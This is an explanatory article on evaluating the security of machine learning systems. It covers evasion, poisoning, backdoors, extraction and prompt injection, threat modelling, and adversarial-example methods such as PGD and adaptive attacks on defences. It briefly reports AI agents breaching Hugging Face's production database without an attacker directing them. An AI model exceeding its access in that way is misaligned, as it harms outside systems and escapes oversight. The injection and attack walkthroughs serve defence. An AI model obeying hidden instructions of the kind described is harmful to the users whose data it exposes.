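# Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems and the Research Agendas of National Cyber Agencies

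## What is tested, and who sets the questions

Security evaluation of a machine learning system tests what an attacker could make the system do, reveal or lose, under stated assumptions about that attacker. A machine learning (ML) model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers fitted to data, rather than from hand-written rules. Spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition software and chatbots all contain one. The system includes the model, the data that feeds it, the software that acts on its outputs and the people who check those outputs.

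The owners of machine learning systems do much of the testing. National cyber agencies shape it by publishing guidance and naming the problems that nobody can yet test for or defend against. The UK's agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

### Training, use and the limits of ordinary testing

Training starts with examples, which for a spam filter are emails labeled "spam" or "not spam". The training program predicts a label for each email, computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Given n examples x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the goal is to find parameters θ that make the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), small, where f_θ(x) is the model's output for the input x. After many rounds, the developer freezes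 the parameters and uses the model on new, unlabeled emails. A large language model is trained on text by the same kind of procedure, and its basic task is to predict the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. Some systems continue training on user data after release, which engineers call continual learning.

Testers of ordinary software compare a program's behaviour with a specification, and when the two differ, a programmer finds and changes the faulty lines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes Kate S, the NCSC's data science research lead, on why this is hard to do with ML. To secure software, its owner needs to understand how a component works, look for weaknesses, and then fix or accept them. A model's internal logic relies on data, and it is "often challenging (or even impossible) to fully understand why it's doing what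 it's doing". She thinks this is why ML components have had less scrutiny than other software.

Reading a spam filter's code reveals almost nothing about which emails it will block, because the same code trained on different emails produces a different filter. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, its guidance for developers, states that whoever collects, processes and labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. A security evaluator therefore has to ask about things a code review would not cover, such as who labelled the data.

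ML systems also lack a specification to test against. Developers use ML for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, and no document lists the right answer for every photograph or email. Instead, they hold back some labelled examples from training and measure the share that the model gets right. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's post put the number of possible inputs in the billions, which is, if anything, too low. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A good score on ten thousand test images is evidence about similar images, but an attacker can send different ones.

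Repairing a model also differs from repairing conventional software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website form, and developers can close the hole with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from running user input as commands. A model's wrong decision arises from many parameters at once rather than from a single line of code, and the same parameters produce right decisions elsewhere. The owner can retrain the model with the troublesome example added, but the NCSC warns that retraining may wipe out correct behaviour and advises owners to treat the result as a new model. Under continual learning, a new version may appear several times a day, and the system's security is an open question again each time.

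The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) called the field immature and ruled out any assurance of complete security. The May 2024 revision drops the word "immature" from that passage but keeps the rest of the judgement. Both versions direct designers to consider the wider system, including what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose and who would notice, since the model cannot be trusted to report it. A fixed rule outside the model, such as a limit on the payments it may approve, is ordinary software and can be tested by ordinary methods.

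### Four families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model to cause a wrong decision. The altered input is called an adversarial example. It may be a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, or malware rearranged so that a detector classifies it as harmless.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data or its labels to change what the model learns. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or may want to plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Backdoors are hard for testers to find because the model does well on ordinary test data, which does not contain the trigger. Attackers can also tamper with the model directly. The NCSC cites researchers who altered a language model to give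 false output and then uploaded it to a public model library, disguised as a clean copy of a popular model.

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends many queries and studies the answers to copy the model or learn about its training data. The attacker may try to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct the data itself (model inversion). These attacks change nothing in the system, so the only trace may be an unusual pattern of queries in the logs.

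In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a language model treats as an instruction, against its operator's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something that it later processed. He considers the resemblance to SQL injection misleading because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. The damage grows when the model is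 part of an agent, with tools that let it send emails or change files. The designer should then assume that an attacker can do whatever those tools allow.

Official lists classify attacks in other ways. The NCSC counts prompt injection as evasion because both use a crafted input to make the model misbehave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates predictive from generative systems, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, and lists evasion under predictive systems, prompt injection under generative ones and poisoning under both. A later NCSC paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, has seven classes, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model. Two evaluations that claim to cover "evasion" may therefore have tested different things, so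 a reader has to check what the testers allowed the attacker to access or change.

### Access and success rates

How successful an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to an input will change the output, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The NCSC calls these "open box" and "closed box", and CyBOK, a reference work on cyber security, places attackers with partial knowledge between the two.

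A system's place on this scale can change. If a company builds a service on a freely downloadable model and says so in its publicity, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack with full access to it, and then try the attack on the service. Security researchers call this a transfer attack, and it has a fair chance of working because the two models share so much. Extraction has a similar effect because the attacker can practice on the stolen copy. A service that returns a precise confidence score with each decision also gives an attacker more information than one that returns only the decision.

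The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Whether testers count attempts or tasks can change the figure a great deal. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attacker can try ten times on each task, the attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of tasks, assuming the attempts are independent. Testers could correctly report the same weakness as either 5% or 40%. They should also state the attacker's goal, because it is easier to make a face recognition system fail to recognise someone than to make it mistake that person for a particular colleague. Inputs that the model already got wrong before anyone altered them should not count as the attacker's successes.

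### Attack, accident and misuse

Security evaluation tests whether someone can attack the system. People often confuse this with testing whether the system fails by accident, or whether somebody can use it to attack others.

Accidental failure comes from inputs unlike the training data, gradual change in the world or plain error. Testers estimate it by sampling the inputs that the system is likely to meet. A low accident rate is poor evidence of security. A model that errs on one ordinary input in a thousand may be good enough for its job, but an attacker who finds that input can make the model fail every time by sending it repeatedly. In operation, accidental failures and attacks can look identical. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the UK Foreign Office, lists the difficulty of telling a normal malfunction from a deliberate attack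 among the ways in which states could misjudge one another. The finding comes from working through five scenarios, so it describes a plausible danger but does not show how often such confusion arises.

How AI can be used against others depends on what the system can do for a willing user. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes software that uses a group of AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses. Security testers built such tools for legitimate work, and criminals then adopted them. The intelligence firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running them on 8,105 hosts. The NCSC's advice on these tools is about defending ordinary networks, through measures such as closing exposed services and replacing default passwords. It does not address whether the agents themselves would resist a prompt injection.

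Agents make these questions harder to separate. An attacker who takes over an agent by prompt injection can use its tools against third parties. Agents have also broken into outside systems with no attacker directing them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts OpenAI's admission that a combination of its models breached Hugging Face, which hosts ML models, and reached the company's production database. An evaluation limited to outside attackers would not have tested for that.

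### Early work and Rubinstein's project

The field grew out of spam filtering. *How to attack and defend an AI system* (2024), a primer by the law firm Clifford Chance, cites a 2004 demonstration in which one spam filter learned to beat another. Two years later, Marco Barreno and colleagues considered machine learning more generally in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They sorted attacks partly by whether the attacker influences the training or only probes the finished model, a division that survives in the distinction between poisoning and evasion. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli turned such lists into a procedure in which the evaluator specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, simulates the attacks that follow from them, and measures how performance falls.

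Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to a much wider audience with *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They showed that changes invisible to a person could make a successful classifier mislabel an image, and that a second network with different training often mislabeled the same altered image. They called these images adversarial examples.

Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne wanted people who were not researchers to be able to use such attacks. His project, "Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems", had a grant of $98,532 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the technical plan, but the project is older, since *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016) already describes it.

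The plan treats an attack as the reverse of training. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, whereas evasion keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input x by δ to raise the loss L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with δ kept within a permitted size. Rubinstein proposed to solve such problems by projected subgradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most helps the attacker and moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step went too far. Poisoning has the same form, except that the attacker changes the training examples, and each step has to account for how the model would retrain on them. The directions come from automatic differentiation, which works out from a program's code how its output responds to each input, so one tool could attack many kinds of model without new mathematics for each. The tool requires access to the model's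 internals, so it suits owners testing their own systems but is less informative about what an outsider with black-box access could do.

Rubinstein meant the tool for companies and government agencies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, he compares it to an inspector who walks around a castle looking for holes in the walls, and complains that existing methods left security staff to cope with difficult mathematics. His group altered a photograph of one face so that a recognition system misidentified it as another, quite different face, which he calls a mimicry attack. The article shows one pair of pictures and gives no success rate. By 2024 Rubinstein and his co-authors were working on certified robustness, mathematical proofs that no change below a given size can alter a model's decision. According to the title of one of their papers, such certificates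 "yield better adversarial examples", so the defence also helps attackers.

### Who sets the questions

Cyber agencies such as the NCSC advise organisations on defence and publish research questions they want outsiders to work on. AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test advanced models. ITPro reports that AISI has access to major US models before their release. Public and private research funders choose which projects to pay for, as the Future of Life Institute did with Rubinstein's. Academic centres develop the methods. The UVA Security Research Group's *ISMR 2019* describes one of them, the US Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which has five years of National Science Foundation support to devise "tools, metrics and methods" for managing security weaknesses. Standards bodies set shared terms and expectations, as NIST did in 2025 when it finalised its voluntary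 guidelines on attacks against AI.

Their work overlaps most in areas that current tests don't cover. According to Digital Watch's summary, the NCSC's paper on the seven attack classes finds that many ML-specific defences are immature or little used, and calls for more research, particularly on attacks against the hardware a model runs on and attacks by the party that trains it.

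## Deciding what to test: the threat model

No evaluator can run every attack on the official lists. An evaluation therefore begins with a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The NCSC tells developers to model the threats to their systems, but its principles "do not provide a checklist". In practice, the evaluator lists what is worth protecting, diagrams the system and marks every point where outside data enters, describes the likely attackers, ranks the threats, and chooses tests for the highest-ranked ones.

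The example here is an invented benefits office. It uses an image classifier to flag forged identity documents and a language-model agent to read applicants' letters, look up case files and draft emails. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers real public bodies in a similar position, which use trained models, including large language models, for decisions and routine tasks.

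### Assets, entry points and attackers

The office's main assets are the benefit money, the personal data in the case files and a service that keeps running. A classifier that wrongly flags genuine passports also harms applicants by delaying payments they need. The classifier is a minor asset, although a forger with a copy could test forgeries on it without the office noticing.

The evaluator then draws the system as boxes and arrows, and marks each arrow that carries data somebody outside the office could have written. The upload page for identity documents and the applicants' letters are obvious. Others are easy to miss:

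- Case files contain statements that applicants wrote years ago, so the agent reads outside text again whenever it looks up a file.
- The office retrains its classifier every year on documents from past applications, which makes today's uploads next year's training data.
- The agent's language model came from a public download site.

Going through the model's lifecycle stage by stage helps to find such arrows. The engineering company Roke did this when it developed security principles for machine learning, matching each principle to a weakness in the lifecycle and to the attacks that could exploit it.

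The drawing also has to show where outputs go. In this office, documents that the classifier passes go straight to payment, while an examiner looks at the flagged ones. The agent cannot send an email until a clerk presses a button, but its login opens every case file, not just the letter writer's.

For each entry point, the evaluator writes down who might use it. One entry could read: "A forger wants the classifier to pass a fake passport. He knows that software checks the image, but not which model it uses. He can upload documents, and learns two days later whether the claim went ahead. He has about £2,000 and can make about twenty claims before the fraud team notices." If the evaluator wrote only "an attacker fools the classifier", testers could give themselves the model's parameters or a million attempts, and they would learn little about whether this forger could succeed.

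### Catalogues of attacks

Published catalogues provide standard names for attacks and help the evaluator find threats missing from the drawing. The most systematic is NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to disrupt the service (availability), make the system give wrong results (integrity) or learn something secret (privacy). For generative systems, the catalogue adds misuse, which means getting around the developer's protections against harmful use.

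Their list of capabilities for predictive systems is especially useful for filling in the "access" part of a threat model. It covers control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to query the model. It also includes a "label limit", for attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data must also control later inputs, to show the trigger to the finished model. At the benefits office, one person could do both by uploading documents in two different years.

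Each attack in the index has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2025) mapped the risks in its AI supply chain guidance to the NIST identifiers, and agencies from seven other countries, including the UK's NCSC, co-signed the guidance. NIST has since logged an error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone citing an identifier should check the correction notice.

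The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional attacks on the platform around the model, so an evaluator who works only from the index will miss threats such as stolen passwords. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, since that depends on the use.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of network intrusion techniques. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, reproduces the ATLAS entry on model files that can run code when opened (AML.T0011.000). The entry lists defences, including code signing and an inventory of the AI components in a product. It also gives the technique the maturity label "realized", which ATLAS uses for techniques that attackers have employed in real incidents. This label is valuable evidence for ranking threats,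 and NIST's index has nothing like it.

The NCSC's 2026 paper offers a common language for attacks on ML, with fewer and broader categories. Digital Watch summarises the seven classes as characterising a model, inverting it, poisoning data, malicious training, and interfering with a model's inputs, stored files or hardware. A table links each class to one or more of eight attacker goals, such as reconnaissance, wasting resources or gaining wider access to the system. The goals help an evaluator explain a threat to a manager, but the classes are too broad for choosing a test. A doctored passport and a letter with hidden instructions would presumably both count as input manipulation, yet testing for them takes different skills and equipment.

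### Ranking the threats

The benefits office ends up with six threats. Using its own judgement, it scores each from 0 to 1 on access (how easily the attacker can reach the entry point), ease (how little skill, time and money the attack takes) and harm. The final score is the three numbers multiplied together, then by ten. Multiplying works here because a threat should score close to zero when the attacker has no way in, however bad the damage would be.

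| Threat | NIST identifier | Access | Ease | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter with hidden instructions makes the agent copy someone else's case file into an email | NISTAML.015 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| A forger alters a fake document until the classifier passes it | NISTAML.025 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| A thief reads case files with a clerk's stolen password | None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
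| A downloaded model contains malicious code | NISTAML.051 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fraudsters plant a backdoor through documents that the office later trains on | NISTAML.023 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A forger copies the classifier by querying it | NISTAML.031 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The letter comes first because anybody can send one and the agent's login gives access to every file. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* also supports a high score, as it reports a growing number of real-world examples. The backdoor scores low because the fraudsters would have to get mislabelled forgeries past the examiners and then wait for the next retraining.

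Some of these guesses matter more than others. The score would be 7.2 only if the clerk who presses the send button caught no bad drafts. If clerks caught half of them, the score would drop to 3.6, level with the stolen password and just below the altered document. The office can measure this instead of guessing, by slipping some bad drafts into the queue and counting how many the clerks stop.

### FRAME, an automated method

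Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate this kind of ranking for owners who know their system but not the research on attacking ML. The owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire that a language model has reworded to suit the system. The answers become feasibility factors between 0 and 1. One factor is how easily the attacker can manipulate the training data, and another is how much feedback the model gives. For each attack a, FRAME multiplies the factors that the attack depends on:

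F(a) = ∏ Score(f)

An attack that depends on three factors scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 gets their product, 0.2. FRAME multiplies this by a factor for how easily the attacker can deliver the attack digitally and, separately, by a factor for how easily they can deliver it physically, for example with a printed pattern in front of a camera. It adds a small constant to each result so that none is zero, takes the logarithm, and rescales the values so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

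FRAME then takes a success rate from published research and multiplies it by feasibility to get a likelihood for each route, L_d for digital and L_p for physical. It combines the two as 1 − (1 − L_d)(1 − L_p), multiplies the result by the impact and by ten, and caps the score at ten. Separate rules set the score to zero where the attack is impossible, for example when it needs confidence scores but the attacker sees only final decisions.

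Because of the rescaling, a system's most feasible attack always gets a feasibility of 1, however well the owner defends the system. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system but are a poor way to compare two systems. The impact formula, ∏(1 − Score(i)), looks like a misprint, because it falls as the damage gets worse, while in the accompanying text, impact rises with severity. The formula 1 − ∏(1 − Score(i)) would fit the text.

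The success rates also warrant some caution. ChatGPT-4o extracted them from academic papers, and their average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 random records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. When FRAME finds no exact match for a system, it uses less similar cases and gives them less weight.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six deployed systems, including an email malware classifier, a satellite communication system and a model that scores product reviews for an online shop. For the review model, they assumed an attacker who poses as a buyer. The top threat, with a score of 5.984, was submitting variations of a review and watching which ones the site displayed higher. Developers and researchers close to each system said whether they agreed with the top threats. Three experts in adversarial ML then discussed each case and rated the results together, giving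 an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy across the six systems.

These ratings measure only agreement with FRAME's ranking, because the researchers did not attack any of the six systems to test it. The people who filled in the questionnaires also judged the output, and the experts saw the ranking before giving their own opinion, which may have swayed them. The evidence would be more convincing if the experts had ranked the threats before seeing FRAME's output. The experts did notice that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although monitoring could catch an attacker who sends thousands. That omission could change the ranking for a forger who can make only twenty claims.

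### Attackers nobody meets

Much of the research behind these success rates assumes a white-box attacker who computes gradients to find which change to an input will mislead the model most. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use much simpler tactics, and that this is why practitioners have not made defences against such research attacks a priority. The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the paper, is also an author of the NIST taxonomy.

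The group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning model to detect phishing websites. In one month the model had been unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest the researchers found decades-old tricks.

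Researchers usually count an attacker's queries and treat an attack that needs fewer as better, but time and expertise also matter outside the laboratory. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial ML among 1,549 from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

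They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where beating one model achieves very little because several layers combine ML with other techniques. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond instantly, so spammers learn little from their attempts.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders do not have a detector's parameters and usually cannot query it. Attackers also cannot alter the properties of network traffic freely, because those properties constrain one another. The objection suits the paper's proposal to do without a dedicated defence.

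None of this proves that sophisticated attacks don't happen. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample consisted of pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would not have included a page that the detector confidently misclassified as legitimate. The researchers' own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

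A similar question arises about attacks on the AI supply chain. ASD focuses its guidance on what is specific to AI, but notes that general supply chain risk management still applies. The malicious download in the benefits office's table would arrive like any other infected file, and code signing is a standard software defence against it.

### When a strong attacker is a useful bound

Researchers have good reason to assume a powerful attacker, because the result also limits what weaker attackers can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and explain that the main purpose of these attacks is to test systems and defences against the worst case. If a strong attacker can take every action available to a weak one, the strong attacker's best result must be at least as good as the weak one's. So if the best possible white-box attack gets 3%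 of forged documents past the classifier, no forger limited to some of the white-box attacker's actions can get more than 3% past it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes this approach to the objection, treating an attacker who does not use gradients as one who runs much the same search but picks changes at random. That is an assumption, and the phishing contest suggests that some of these attackers work quite differently.

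The argument holds only if the strong attacker has every option the weak one has. Many studies of image classifiers allow the attacker only small changes to a test image, but a forger is not limited to these. He can photograph the passport under bad lighting, or buy a genuine one belonging to somebody who looks like him. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the standard research threat model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

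It also requires the testers to have found the strong attacker's best attack, or something close to it, because a failed attempt shows only that one attack failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences stopped gradient-based attacks from working without making the model any harder to fool. Its adapted attacks got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

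Even a valid bound covers only the part of the system that the testers attacked. A classifier can do very well in testing and still not stop an attacker who uses a stolen password. A bound can also be too loose to help. If a white-box attacker succeeds 95% of the time, a forger limited to twenty attempts might succeed almost as often or almost never.

### Choosing the tests

For the letter, the office needs a copy of the agent with invented case files. Testers get the same access as an ordinary applicant. An attack succeeds if the draft email contains another person's details, and testers should record separately whether the clerk would have sent it. They should also plant instructions in old case files, because the agent reads those too.

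The altered document calls for two tests. In the first, a tester who knows about forgery gets twenty attempts and sees only whether each claim goes ahead. In the second, testers have the model's parameters and as much time as the budget allows. If the second test produces few successes after a serious effort, the office has some reassurance about forgers who rely on altering the image. If it produces many, the first test better indicates the present danger, and the office knows how much greater that danger would be if the model leaked.

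The stolen password belongs in an ordinary penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the network. The office can check the downloaded model's source and signature before anyone opens the file. Testing for the backdoor and the copied classifier can wait, provided that the office records why it left them out and what would make it reconsider. Monthly retraining would be a reason to reconsider the backdoor. Showing applicants a confidence score would be a reason to reconsider copying, because it would make the classifier much easier to copy.

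## Testing whether altered inputs cause wrong decisions

In the benefits office's stricter test for forgeries, the testers use the classifier's parameters to calculate which alterations to a fake passport will mislead it most. Most white-box evasion tests use this calculation. Testers can easily get it wrong, and they will then report that a weak model is robust.

### The attacker's calculation

The testers start with an input x and its correct label y, here a scan of a fake passport and the label "forged". They look for the change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible without exceeding a bound ε:

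maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Raising the loss pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. In a colour photograph, those numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255. Researchers often set ε to 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight steps, and people barely notice the difference. Some tests instead use the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A limit on the L2 norm allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay almost the same.

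*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into those that set a limit on how much an input can change and cause as many errors as possible within it, and those that find the smallest change that causes an error. The second type is more informative because testers can use the smallest change to work out the result for any limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the method in Rubinstein's plan, is the standard method for a fixed bound. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb the loss:

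1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it began, put it back at the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection. Values below 0 or above 255 also go back to the nearest valid number.
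5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps a hundred times, and keep any altered image that the model gets wrong.
6. Begin again from other random points, because a single search can get stuck.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(xₜ), y))), where Π is the projection. If a pixel value starts at 100, the bound is 8 and α is 2, four upward moves bring the value to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value goes back down to 106.

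Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studies adaptive attacks against defences for language models, including defences against prompt injection. It notes that simple algorithms like PGD break image defences far more effectively than any human could.

### A linear example

A simple model shows why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the document "forged" if the total is above zero. A fake passport scores 0.2, so the classifier correctly labels it "forged".

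The forger can change each feature by up to 0.03. He lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one, each by the full 0.03. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and a thousand of them lower it by 0.3, to −0.1, so the passport passes. In general, an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can move a linear score by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, so a limit of just over 0.02 would have been enough here.

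If the forger had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The typical shift in the score would have been 0.0003 × √1000, or about 0.01, and the classifier would still have detected the forgery. Testers who only add random noise to their images will therefore miss this weakness. The number of features also matters, because with 100 features and the same weights, the forger could move the score by only 0.03.

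In a linear model, the best direction in which to change the input is the same everywhere, so one step finds the best attack. A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recomputes it at every step.

### Counting the worst result for each input

Testers usually run several attacks, since an image that survives one may fall to another. They count an image towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The results below are invented:

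| Image | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The model is 60% accurate under each attack alone, but its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three attacks, is 20%. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all three attacks in private and send only the image that works.

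Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a small test in the documentation for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The model classified 46 of 50 unaltered images correctly, or 92%. A simple PGD attack reduced accuracy to 58%. A better version of PGD fooled the model on 19 of the 46 images, leaving accuracy at 54%. Another attack on the remaining 27 images fooled the model on one more, for a final robust accuracy of 52%.

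The attacks turned 20 of the model's 46 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 43%. Cinà and colleagues' formula also counts the four images the model got wrong without an attack, which raises the rate to 24 of 50, or 48%.

### Why published defences kept failing

Robust accuracy comes from the strongest attack that the testers tried, and for published defences somebody has found a stronger one again and again.

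In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got around ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which they wrote with Anish Athalye, followed in 2018. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The developers of those thirteen knew they should test their defences with attacks tailored to the design, and had tried to, but their tests were incomplete. Tramèr's group chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general.

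*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Academics typically no longer regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, and attack papers now tend to break several at once by exploiting a common flaw.

### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

The flaw is often a masked gradient, also called an obfuscated gradient. Suppose a developer protects a classifier by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel rarely changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The testers see high robust accuracy, but an attacker can still push pixel values across the rounding boundaries.

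Randomness in a defence can also make gradients unreliable. If the defence resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient from one run may be misleading on the next. A model can also be so confident in its answers that the computed loss is flat and the gradient rounds to zero.

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. For rounding, testers run the image through the whole system but compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, which works because rounding changes each value only a little. For random resizing, they average the gradient over many runs. For an overconfident model, they compute the loss from the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If the defence has a detector that rejects suspicious images, they add the detector's score to the attack's objective, which steers the search towards images that get past both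 the model and the detector.

These mistakes also appear in recent work. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews nine sources on robustness testing, describes two cases from 2025. The first is diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up an input before classification. It seemed robust until researchers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. The second is TRADES, a well-established training method that masks gradients under some combinations of settings. A developer using it could therefore get a misleading score just by choosing the wrong batch size.

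### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a poor evaluation from the published numbers. The following results suggest that the attack failed for technical reasons:

- Accuracy stays above zero when testers remove the bound. Without a bound, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so a working attack should always succeed. The exception is a model that gives some label whatever the input.
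- A single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD, which takes many steps towards the same goal.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random changes within the bound cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy hardly falls as the bound grows.
- Accuracy is still falling when the testers stop adding steps or restarts.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of healthy results for a network trained to resist PGD. The network's accuracy under attack was 46.95% at a bound of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The test set has ten equally common classes, so a model that gave every image the same label would score 10% at any bound, only slightly below the network's score at 32/255.

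These checks catch only attacks that malfunction in visible ways, so a test can pass them all and still be weak. Testers still have to read the defence's code and consider how they would get around it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

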